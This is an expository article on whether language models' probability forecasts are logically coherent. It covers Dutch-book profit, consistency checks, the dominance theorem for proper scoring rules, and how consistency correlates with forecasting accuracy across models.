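This difference alone could account for most of the disagreement. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 stock events in one query, its incoherence fell almost to zero. They did not test the other 14 models this way, so the effect on Mistral Small is unknown.

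Another Prophet Arena experiment also suggests that models answer inconsistently. On a subset of 100 events, the researchers asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes", then averaged the "yes" answer with 100% minus the "no" answer. Averaging would have changed nothing if the two answers had always added up to 100%, but it changed the Brier score for all five models, for example from 0.173 to 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4. At least some of the answers must therefore have contradicted each other, although random variation between queries could be part of the reason.

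#### Market prices and tolerances

Prophet Arena also gives the models current market prices, which are already nearly consistent. For one football match, the prices implied chances of 74% for Real Madrid, 15% for a draw and 14% for Al Hilal, a total of 103%. GPT-4o answered 70%, 20% and 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 79%, 13% and 8%. Both sets add up to 100%, so the models did more than copy the prices, but the prices needed little correction. Andrews and Sarkar provide only past returns, and the model has to work out each probability from them.

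The two studies also differ in what they count as a contradiction. Prophet Arena's score is pass or fail, with some tolerance, while the Dutch-book profit reflects errors of even a fraction of a percentage point. If a model's probabilities for the four ranges of returns add up to 101%, a trader can sell a quarter of a ticket on each range and make 0.25 cents per dollar staked. The average profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.2 cents, so its four probabilities add up to within 0.8 points of 100%, and it would pass with a tolerance of one point.

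The profit also varied a lot around its average. It was at least 0.1 cents for 48 of the 100 pairs of stock and date, at least 0.5 cents for 15 and at least 1 cent for 6, so contradictions were common but large ones were rare.

Tolerance can't explain the results for the least coherent models, because their contradictions exceed any reasonable limit. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B were in both studies. They passed Prophet Arena's test on 99.4% of events, and both were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns.

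The two findings are compatible because current models can usually make a list of probabilities add up when they see the whole list, but are much less reliable when asked each question separately.

### Linked events

Andrews and Sarkar also tested whether contradictions grow when events are more closely connected. In one experiment, they showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks and asked about each stock's next-day return. They then added 16 questions about both stocks together, such as whether one stock will fall sharply and the other will rise slightly. These questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, an increase larger than the baseline figure. Adding questions about combinations of days had a similar effect.

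Adding questions of any kind can raise the profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set has eight events: the four ranges for stock A's return and four combinations of a range for A with a range for B.

In a "linked" set, the four combinations pair one range for A with each of the four ranges for B, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range for A. In a "dispersed" set, each combination uses a different range for A. None of those ranges is fully broken down, so each combination only has to be no more likely than its range for A.

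Suppose the model gives stock A a 16% chance of a sharp rise. A linked set also includes four questions, each combining a sharp rise in A with one of the four possible results for B, and the model answers 3%, 6%, 6% and 4%. These add up to 19% instead of 16%, so the answers are incoherent, and a trader who stakes 20 cents on each of the five events can guarantee a profit of 0.6 cents. A dispersed set would include only one of the combinations, and the answers would then be coherent because each combination's chance is below 16%.

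For two stocks, the average profit was 0.00097 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones (95% confidence interval 0.00081 to 0.0012). For similar sets about one stock on two different days, the difference was 0.0021 (0.0019 to 0.0023). The linked and dispersed sets in each comparison had the same number of events, so the closer logical relationships must be the cause.

But this does not necessarily mean that the model reasons worse about linked events. If it answers each question in a separate session, its answers can't depend on which questions the tester later groups together. The errors may be just as large in a dispersed set but go undetected because fewer constraints apply. Either way, a user who combines many separate forecasts about connected events is more likely to run into a contradiction than one who uses only one or two.

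### Questions about distant years

Paleka and colleagues' 2028 benchmark combines its 900 questions into 300 tuples for each of the ten checks. The questions include whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028, and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by then. The prompt used to generate the questions gave October 1, 2024 as the current date, so that they would still be open on that day.

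When told to reason before answering, GPT-4o had an average arbitrage score of 0.029 and an average frequentist score of 0.172. It failed about two-thirds of the conditional and double conditional checks, and 58% of the "but" checks. Its average arbitrage score was about half of o1-mini's on nearer events, but the models differed as well as the questions, so this does not show that distant questions are easier.

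*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports results on the same benchmark for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025. Its averages, 0.031 and 0.172, were almost identical to GPT-4o's. It was worse on negation, with an arbitrage score of 0.043 against GPT-4o's 0.033, and better on the "but" check, with 0.040 against 0.050. A version with extra training on forecasting questions had an average arbitrage score of 0.026.

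Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3-8B is a good guide to the models of late 2026, and the benchmark is becoming less suitable for testing new models. A model that knows Australia's growth figures for 2025 and 2026 may already be able to rule out a "yes", and a model can easily give consistent answers when it knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues note that accidentally training on the questions does less harm than with an ordinary benchmark, because there are no answers to memorize. They still suggest keeping part of any similar set secret, so that developers can't train a model specifically to pass it.

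The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected from GPT-OSS-120B reach further ahead, to single trading days two, five and ten years away:

| Time ahead | Average Dutch-book profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| 5 years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The intervals overlap too much to show a trend. The lack of a clear trend may be particular to this kind of question. One day's return is no more complicated ten years from now than two years from now, whereas a question about a country's government depends on more intervening events the further away the date is.

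### Results from 2026

Other tests in 2026 suggest that models mostly follow the simplest rules but still fail when a question requires more inference. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models rated "A and B" as more likely than A. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%.

The same five models did much worse on "dose-response" items, which test whether a probability moves in the expected direction as a condition gets stronger. They reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of cases in English, and Gemini Flash 3 did so in 47% in Japanese. A reversal may be a mistake about cause and effect rather than a contradiction, unless the stronger condition logically includes the weaker one.

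*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a version of the expected evidence check. The model reads a short set of invented records and has to infer a fact that they do not state. In one example, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model sees the sources' track records and has to judge whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless.

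In separate queries, the model gives four probabilities: that the plant will close, that the Gazette is a careful source, that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful, and that it will close if the Gazette is careless. The correct values for the last three are 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, which imply a 30.7% chance of closure (0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374). A coherent model's direct answer must match the figure its other answers imply, even if all four answers are wrong.

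Potash measures the gap in log-odds, so a direct answer of 40% when the other answers imply 30.7% is a gap of 0.41. The average gap was 0.08 (1.5 percentage points) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 (1.9 percentage points) for Claude Opus 5.5. The averages for the other models ranged from 0.15 for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The models were mostly consistent on simple checks. Their probabilities for all the possible states of the hidden fact typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%, even though each came from a separate query. The gaps were also close to zero on the simpler problems when the records stated every number. They were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the event depended on several linked claims. In those cases, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

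Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting contradictions from random variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across all three wordings, so asking again would not help.

The lasting errors had no common direction. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, about 400 to 500 per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third.

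These results come from 95 problems, and the models did not all run at the same level of reasoning effort. The problems are about invented records that contain all the relevant evidence. When a model forecasts a real election, it must decide what evidence matters, and may do so differently for each related question. An average gap of under two percentage points on Potash's problems therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would be as coherent about real events.

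## What consistency can and cannot prove about accuracy

For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score however the questions resolve. This is a theorem, so a contradiction proves some inaccuracy before any question resolves. But the error it proves may be a small part of the total, and forecasts without any contradictions can still be completely wrong.

### The dominance theorem

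One set of forecasts dominates another if it scores better in every possible outcome. De Finetti linked dominance to coherence in 1974, using squared error as the score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the link for every continuous proper scoring rule. If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set dominates it, and if it is coherent, every other set scores worse in at least one outcome.

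In their example, the first event cannot happen without the second. Suppose the first is a Democrat winning the presidency with at least 300 electoral votes, and the second is a Democrat winning at all. A forecaster gives the first event 95% and the second 55%, which is incoherent. The table compares the summed squared error of these forecasts with the errors of two coherent sets.

| Outcome | 95%, 55% | 60%, 90% | 75%, 75% |
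|---|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only the second happens | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent sets of forecasts beat the incoherent set in every row, but neither coherent set beats the other in every row. We can therefore rule out the incoherent set by logic alone, but we can't choose between the coherent sets that way.

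The theorem applies to a finite list of events. It requires a proper scoring rule, and the total score must be the sum of the scores for each event. Suppose a tester used the absolute error, which isn't proper, instead of the squared error. Answers of 60% and 60% to a question and its negation would then have a total error of 1 whatever happened. A coherent pair, *p* and 1 − *p*, would have a total error of 2(1 − *p*) if the event happened and 2*p* if it didn't. These can't both be less than 1, so no coherent pair would dominate the incoherent one.

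Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) covers scores that are not simple sums, and *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) covers infinite collections of forecasts.

### Proof for the Brier score

A forecaster's answers to *n* questions can be treated as the coordinates of a point, *q*. Each possible outcome is also a point, *w*, with a 1 for every yes and a 0 for every no. The summed squared error is the squared distance from *q* to the point for the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points. They form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays inside the set.

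Let *π* be the coherent point nearest to *q*. Move from *π* a small fraction *t* of the way toward any outcome *w*. The new point is still coherent, and its squared distance from *q* is:

|q − π|² − 2t(q − π)·(w − π) + t²|w − π|²

If the product (q − π)·(w − π) were positive, a small enough *t* would make this distance less than |q − π|², and *π* would not be the nearest coherent point. The product must therefore be zero or negative. Geometrically, the lines from *π* to *q* and from *π* to *w* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. It follows that:

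|q − w|² = |q − π|² + |π − w|² − 2(q − π)·(w − π) ≥ |q − π|² + |π − w|²

Moving from *q* to *π* therefore lowers the summed squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever the outcome. In the election example, the nearest coherent forecasts are 75% and 75%. Each answer moves by 0.2, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The error falls by exactly 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the second happens.

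The proof requires only that the set of acceptable forecasts is convex and contains every possible outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this to extend the result to partial sets of checks. A forecaster that repairs its answers to satisfy one check gets the guaranteed improvement on those answers, even if they still fail other checks.

This works for seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. The other three multiply probabilities, and the answers that satisfy them do not form a convex set. For example, a forecaster passes the conditional check if it gives 100% to A, 0% to B given A, and 0% to A and B together. It also passes with 0%, 100% and 0%. But the average of these answers, 50%, 50% and 0%, fails because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 0%. The arbitrage metric still covers the conditional checks, because it measures how much a repair is certain to improve the logarithmic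 score.

A repair that is certain to improve one score can worsen another. Suppose a model answers 1% to a question and 50% to its paraphrase. The arbitrage repair changes both answers to about 9%, which raises the summed squared error from 1.23 to 1.65 if the event happens.

### How much error a contradiction proves

The forecaster that gives 60% to each of two events, exactly one of which must happen, has a summed squared error of 0.52 whichever event happens. The nearest coherent forecasts, 50% and 50%, score 0.50. The improvement of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two pairs of forecasts, 0.1² + 0.1².

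If the first event's true chance is instead 95%, the expected total for the two 60% answers is still 0.52. A forecaster that answered 95% and 5% would score 0.005 if the first event happened and 1.805 if it did not, for an expected total of 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 1.805 = 0.095. The two 60% answers are worse by 0.425, and repairing the contradiction removes only 0.02 of this. The remaining 0.405 is due to the forecaster not knowing that the first event was very likely, which no consistency check can detect.

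The excess of 0.425 is also the squared distance between the forecaster's answers and the true probabilities (0.35² + 0.55²). The true probabilities are coherent, so they are at least as far from the answers as the nearest coherent point is. The distance to that point is therefore a minimum for the forecaster's error. If the answers are coherent, this minimum is zero, but their coherence doesn't limit how large the error can be.

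For realistic contradictions, the guaranteed improvement is usually small. When the probabilities for a question and its negation add up to *m* more or less than 100%, the repair improves the average Brier score across the two questions by *m*²/4. For a gap of 10 percentage points, about the size that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0025.

The Dutch-book profit gives a similar estimate for larger sets of questions, because it is also a distance to the nearest coherent forecasts. For a profit of *d* on the 14 stock questions in Andrews and Sarkar's basic test, the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score from repairing the contradictions is between *d*²/14 and *d*². At a profit of 0.2, about the average for Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04. At GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.002, it is at most 0.000004.

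### Which answer is wrong

The guarantee covers the total score, so a repair can make an individual answer worse. In an example from Kato, a forecaster answers two questions about each case: whether A will happen, and whether it will not. It answers the first with 100% when A happens and 0% when it does not, and always answers the second with 50%. The two answers add up to 150% or 50%, so they always contradict each other. Moving to the nearest coherent point halves the summed squared error, from 0.25 to 0.125, but changes the perfect answers to the first question from 100% and 0% to 75% and 25%.

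If A happens half the time, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated on both questions, since the event it always gives 50% happens in half the cases. A contradiction therefore proves that the Brier score could be better, but not that any answer is miscalibrated.

If a model's answers still contradict one another after being averaged over many cases, some of them must be miscalibrated. When answers are calibrated, the average answer to each question equals the frequency of the event, and frequencies cannot contradict one another. Kato cites a test of a commercial decision model in which the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels added up to 114% on average. The model can't be calibrated on all three labels, though the test doesn't show which probabilities are wrong.

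Kato developed this argument into a statistical test that needs no correct labels, and ran it on classification models, which sort text into categories instead of forecasting events. All seven main tests gave positive results, meaning that the stated probabilities differed from the true frequencies by an average of at least 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the test. A result of zero would have meant only that the test found no proof of miscalibration.

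Badly written questions can undermine these proofs too, but Kato points out that leaving out a true relation can only make the test weaker.

### Coherent forecasters that are wrong

A forecaster could invent a detailed history of the next ten years and be certain of it, giving 100% to everything that happens in the story and 0% to everything else. If the story does not contradict itself, the answers are consistent and the forecaster passes every check. If reality turns out differently on every question, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Even so, no other set of forecasts would score better in every possible outcome, because this one would score perfectly if the story came true.

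Real models sometimes pass checks in a similar way. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured how confident Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was in its answers to factual questions. When asked to state its confidence, the model tended to report near-certainty whether or not it was right, which made some checks trivial. For example, the probability of getting a two-step question right should equal the product of the probabilities for the two steps, and a model that reports 100% for all three passes this check automatically.

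Matta and colleagues also checked whether the model was more confident about a whole two-step question than about its second step alone, given the correct answer to the first. That should never happen, because the second step is easier. The model's stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, while confidence measured by how often the model repeated the same answer broke it on 31%.

Another check did expose the problem. The model's stated confidence in different answers to the same question should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by about 500 percentage points on average. Dragonevskiy found a similar pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters, whose answers had almost no measured incoherence but were given with close to the maximum confidence on most items.

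A forecaster can also be coherent without any information about the events, by spreading its probability evenly over all combinations of outcomes. Three logically unrelated yes-or-no events have eight combinations, so each combination gets 12.5%. Each event then gets 50%, "A and B" gets 25%, "A or B" gets 75%, and B given A gets 50%. These answers all come from one probability distribution, so they pass all ten checks and the exhaustive test. To produce them, the forecaster only has to work out how the questions are logically related.

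On the stock questions, this forecaster would give each of the four ranges of returns 25%. Its Dutch-book profit would be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.214 whatever the stock did. The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested had Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, so a forecaster that ignored the stock's history would have been perfectly coherent but almost as inaccurate as the worst of them.

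A better-informed forecaster could still be wrong about how events are related. Suppose it gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 50% chance of winning the Senate. It treats the two as independent, so it gives them a 25% chance of winning both. Parties tend to do well or badly in both contests at once, so the true chance might be 40%. The forecaster still passes every check, because probability theory allows the two events to be independent.

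### Answering 50% to everything

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It passes seven of the ten checks in total.

| Check | Result when every answer is 50% | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 50% + 50% = 100% | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 50% = 50% | 0 |
| And-or | 50% + 50% = 50% + 50% | 0 |
| But | 50% against 50% + 50% | 0.170 |
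| Consequence | 50% ≤ 50% | 0 |
| And | 0% ≤ 50% ≤ 50% | 0 |
| Or | 50% ≤ 50% ≤ 100% | 0 |
| Conditional | 50% × 50% = 25%, against 50% | 0.069 |
| Double conditional | 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%, against 50% | 0.185 |
| Expected evidence | 50% = 50% × 50% + 50% × 50% | 0 |

The forecaster fails the "but" check because two separate parts of an event cannot each be as likely as the whole. It fails the two conditional checks because it does not lower its answer when a question adds another requirement.

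The constant forecaster's average arbitrage score over the ten checks is 0.042, better than o1-mini's 0.06, and its average on the frequentist metric is 0.17, against about 0.25 for o1-mini. By either average, a forecaster that provides no information is more consistent than one of the best reasoning models of 2024. The individual checks are more informative. o1-mini did much better than the constant forecaster on the "but" check, where it averaged 0.11, and on the double conditional check, where it averaged no more than 0.04.

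Counting the checks that a forecaster passes can be even more misleading. A forecaster that always answers 0% passes nine of the ten, failing only negation, where its arbitrage score is infinite. But no constant answer passes all ten, because negation requires 50% and the conditional check requires a number that equals its own square, which only 0% and 100% do.

### Whether varied checks require a model of the world

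Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a bad forecaster can pass a single check, but they expect that passing a wide variety of checks "is difficult without a consistent world model". A world model here means an internal picture of how the world works, from which the forecaster derives its answers. If Paleka and colleagues are right, consistency could be evidence of accuracy, though not proof of it.

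The argument from consistency to accuracy assumes that a forecaster without a coherent picture of the world will contradict itself if the checks are varied enough, that logical skill alone cannot prevent these contradictions, and that a picture which produces consistent answers is likely to be roughly true.

There is good reason to think that varied checks catch forecasters with no consistent picture of the world. A forecaster that gives the same answer to every question cannot pass all ten checks, and Matta and colleagues' overconfident model did well on several checks but failed another badly. When testers ask each question in a separate session, a model also has to reach compatible answers independently, and having a stable picture of the world is one way to do so.

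Logical skill may also make a model's answers more consistent without better information about the events. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when one query listed all 14 stock events, although this added no information about the stock. A news headline did add information, but it made the model's answers less coherent.

A model could also use logic to stay consistent across separate sessions, by splitting each question into simpler events, estimating those by a fixed rule, and combining the estimates. The forecaster that spreads its probability evenly passes every test this way. Some of Paleka and colleagues' combined questions make the splitting easy because they list the events as (a) and (b). Logic is less likely to be enough when the relation between questions is not explicit. For example, a model has to know how American elections work to see that winning 300 electoral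 votes means winning the presidency, though it doesn't need to know who is ahead.

It is somewhat plausible that a language model's picture of the world is likely to be true if it is consistent. Models learn from text that mostly describes the same world, so an accurate picture may be the easiest consistent one to learn. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's factual answers should all draw on one consistent internal state of the world, so that learning a new fact changes every answer that depends on it. The paper proposes this as a goal for future training and reports that current models often fail to draw the logical consequences of what they learn.

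Consistent forecasts can also be out of date. A model whose training data ended before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 election could give consistent probabilities for his winning, his losing and his actions in a second term. *Revealed Rationality* points out that the probability distribution behind a set of coherent answers could be terrible.

A model can also contain a lot of knowledge and still contradict itself. Dragonevskiy gives the example of text by two equally common kinds of author, who disagree about whether a claim is true and tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will use a question's style to predict which kind of author wrote it. It might then give the claim a 60% probability when the question is in one style and 40% when it is in the other. More training data of the same kind would not remove the contradiction, because the model already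 predicts the text correctly.

All three premises are weaker for a model that developers have trained to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues warn that such a model could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate, and suggest having an adversary search for checks the model is likely to fail. Pres and colleagues recommend training on correct answers at the same time, to prevent trivial solutions. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, training against contradictions greatly reduced them, but half the runs ended with the model giving uninformative answers.

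For models without such training, the argument gives some reason to expect consistency and accuracy to be correlated. The strength of the correlation depends on whether the more consistent models know more about the world or are only better at logic, and finding that out requires evidence as well as logic.

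## Whether more consistent models forecast better

Three studies have compared language models' consistency with their forecasting accuracy, and in all three the more consistent models were generally more accurate. Each study tested only 9 to 15 forecasters, and the relationship is strong for some consistency checks and absent for others. The studies support using consistency to compare different models, but the evidence is much weaker for comparing versions of one model, and weaker still for deciding which of a model's forecasts to trust.

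### Paleka and colleagues' comparison

Paleka and colleagues built 15 forecasters from nine models: OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Seven forecasters returned only a number and eight reasoned first, with six of the models used both ways.

For each forecaster, the researchers calculated the average violation on each consistency check and the Brier score on questions with known outcomes. They then calculated the correlation between the two measures across forecasters. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

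| Check | Arbitrage metric, website questions | Arbitrage metric, news questions | Frequentist metric, website questions | Frequentist metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
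| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The overall consistency scores all correlate positively with the Brier score, from 0.49 to 0.85. The conditional check has the strongest correlation, at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions by the arbitrage metric. The correlation for negation, the simplest check, is 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that were more consistent about negation tended to be slightly less accurate.

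The correlation also depends on the metric. On the website questions, the expected evidence check has a correlation of 0.20 by one metric and 0.77 by the other, from the same answers. A few extreme contradictions can dominate an average arbitrage score, which may be why the frequentist metric has the higher overall correlation on both sets of questions.

Paleka and colleagues write in their introduction that "for all forecasters we test" their metrics correlate positively with performance on both sets. That is true of the overall scores, but 5 of the 40 correlations for individual checks are negative, all of them on news questions. They do acknowledge that some checks provide little signal. The abstract of the conference version describes the correlation as strong, which fits the correlation of 0.85 better than the one of 0.49.

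### How much a dozen forecasters can show

The researchers left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model when it answered without reasoning. Their scatter plots contain 14 forecasters for the website questions and 12 for the news questions.

With so few, a correlation is a rough estimate. A standard approximation converts a correlation *r* to:

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

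With *n* independent forecasters, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For *r* = 0.62 and *n* = 14, *z* is 0.725 and the standard error is 0.302. The 95% confidence interval for *z* is 0.134 to 1.316, which converts back to correlations of 0.13 to 0.87. The table gives the intervals for the main results.

| Consistency score | Questions | Metric | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
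|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks | Website | Arbitrage | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| All ten checks | Website | Frequentist | 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| All ten checks | News | Arbitrage | 0.49 | −0.12 to 0.83 |
| All ten checks | News | Frequentist | 0.66 | 0.14 to 0.89 |
| Conditional | Website | Arbitrage | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Conditional | News | Arbitrage | 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.91 |
| Negation | News | Arbitrage | −0.36 | −0.77 to 0.27 |

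The overall arbitrage score on news questions could be unrelated to accuracy. The negative result for negation could also be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that consistency about negation makes a forecaster worse.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the forecasters are independent. GPT-4o has the same knowledge with and without reasoning, and the three Llama models share one developer's training methods. The two sets of questions are not independent tests either, since nearly the same forecasters answered both.

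The 0.92 for the conditional check is also the highest of 40 correlations, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Chance alone can't explain it, though, because 14 independent forecasters would produce a correlation that high less than once in 10,000 attempts if the check had no relationship with accuracy. The 0.71 on news questions is probably closer to what a new test would find.

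Paleka and colleagues explain that they left out the worst forecasters because including them would have unfairly favored their own conclusion, presumably since these forecasters were both inaccurate and inconsistent. But someone who uses consistency to predict accuracy can't leave them out, because nobody knows which forecasters are worse than 0.25 until the questions resolve.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. A model with a later cutoff has been trained on more information about the months before an event, so it may get a better Brier score than a stronger model with an earlier cutoff. Paleka and colleagues mention this problem. It probably weakens the correlation, since recent news does little to help a model give compatible answers, but it could strengthen the correlation if the models with the latest data happened to be the most consistent.

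### Why some checks are more informative

Paleka and colleagues describe the "Bayesian" checks, which use conditional questions, as the best indicators of accuracy. The two conditional checks fit this description, but the expected evidence check does not. It also uses conditional questions, yet its correlations on the news questions are only −0.11 and 0.06. The "but" check uses no conditional questions and has correlations of 0.63 and 0.77.

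A better explanation for the news questions may be how each check scores a forecaster that stays close to 50%. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails only the "but", conditional and double conditional checks. On news questions, those three checks have correlations between 0.63 and 0.77, while six of the seven checks it passes have correlations between −0.36 and 0.30.

A weak forecaster that stays near 50% when it is unsure can look very consistent on those checks. Its Brier score is poor, never far below 0.25, so including it weakens or reverses the correlation between consistency and accuracy. The other three checks penalize answers near 50%.

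The detailed scores for two models fit this. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini, answering without reasoning, had an average arbitrage score of 0.030, half that of o1-mini, which reasoned and scored 0.06. GPT-4o-mini was more consistent on nine of the ten checks. But about two-thirds of its total came from the three checks that an always-50% forecaster fails, compared with just over a third of o1-mini's. On the tenth check, the double conditional, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.084, about twice o1-mini's 0.04.

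The "and" check is an exception, since always answering 50% passes it but its correlations on news questions are 0.54 and 0.71. The pattern is also much weaker on the website questions, where the negation and paraphrase checks have fairly high correlations and the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20 by the arbitrage metric. Many news questions are about specific events that were never likely to happen, so being willing to give low probabilities helps a forecaster more there. That might explain why the pattern is clearer on news questions, but with so few forecasters the difference might also be chance.

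A tester who wants an indication of accuracy should therefore give more weight to checks that penalize uninformative answers. The conditional and double conditional checks are the safest choice because their correlations are at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and by both metrics.

### General ability as an explanation

A more capable model may know more about the world and be better at logic. If so, consistency and accuracy would be correlated even if neither directly affected the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result.

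MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, provides a comparison. The error rate on its college-level questions correlates with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The overall consistency scores correlate more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.85 on the website questions and 0.49 and 0.66 on the news questions. Consistency therefore seems to be at least as good an indicator of forecasting accuracy as this exam.

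To see how much of the relationship remains among models with similar exam results, a tester can calculate a partial correlation. Let *a* be the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, *b* the correlation between exam errors and the Brier score, and *c* the correlation between inconsistency and exam errors. The partial correlation is:

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Paleka and colleagues report *a* and *b* but not *c*. With *a* = 0.62 and *b* = 0.55, the partial correlation is 0.48 if *c* is 0.5 and 0.34 if *c* is 0.9. Its minimum over all values of *c* is about 0.34. On the news questions, where *a* = 0.49 and *b* = 0.38, the minimum is 0.33. If the figures all cover the same forecasters, exam results can't explain the whole correlation in this sample.

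The partial correlation of 0.34 is only weak evidence against the general-ability explanation, because a correlation of that size among 14 forecasters could easily arise by chance. The exam is also an imperfect measure of ability, and the researchers had to use the closest available exam result for each forecaster. A better measure might explain more of the correlation.

Someone choosing between two unfamiliar models can use consistency as a guide to accuracy, even if general ability is responsible for both. The guide is less reliable when a developer changes a model in a way that affects its logic but not its knowledge, because consistency may then change without a matching change in accuracy.

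### Comparisons of newer models

#### Stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, most of them from 2026, on next-day stock returns. They report a rank correlation of 0.91 between Dutch-book profit and Brier score. A rank correlation uses only the models' order, so a single very incoherent model can't dominate it. The approximate 95% interval is 0.75 to 0.97 if the models are treated as independent, but ten of the 15 come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

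The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The 95% interval for the difference between two models' Brier scores excluded zero for 32 of the 105 pairs, while the interval for the difference in profit excluded zero for 101. Much of the accuracy ranking is therefore uncertain.

The narrow range of Brier scores also limits what the result can show about forecasting in general. The best model's score was only 0.017 better than that of a forecaster that ignores the stock's history and gives each range of returns a 25% probability. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, and every model saw the same 60 past returns. The models may have differed mainly in how many avoidable errors they made when turning those returns into probabilities. Knowledge of the subject matters much more in forecasting an election or a war.

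Some of the models may have been trained on the outcomes. The stock returns date from August to December 2025, and Andrews and Sarkar note that several models have training data from after that period. A model that had memorized every return would be perfectly coherent and accurate, so memorization could produce the correlation they found. Memorization probably had little effect, because the prompt gave rescaled returns and did not name the companies. A model that had memorized many of the outcomes would also have scored far better than 0.197.

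A more serious problem is that both scores come from the same answers. If a model makes a careless error in one of its 14 probabilities, that error tends to raise both its Dutch-book profit and its Brier score. The squared-distance bound guarantees part of the correlation, because it sets a minimum error for any incoherent forecast. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, contradictions account for at least 0.003 of its Brier score, compared with a gap of only 0.019 between the best and worst models.

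A tester could reduce this problem by measuring coherence on some stocks and accuracy on others. A random error about one stock would then affect only one score, so any remaining correlation would have to come from more general differences between the models.

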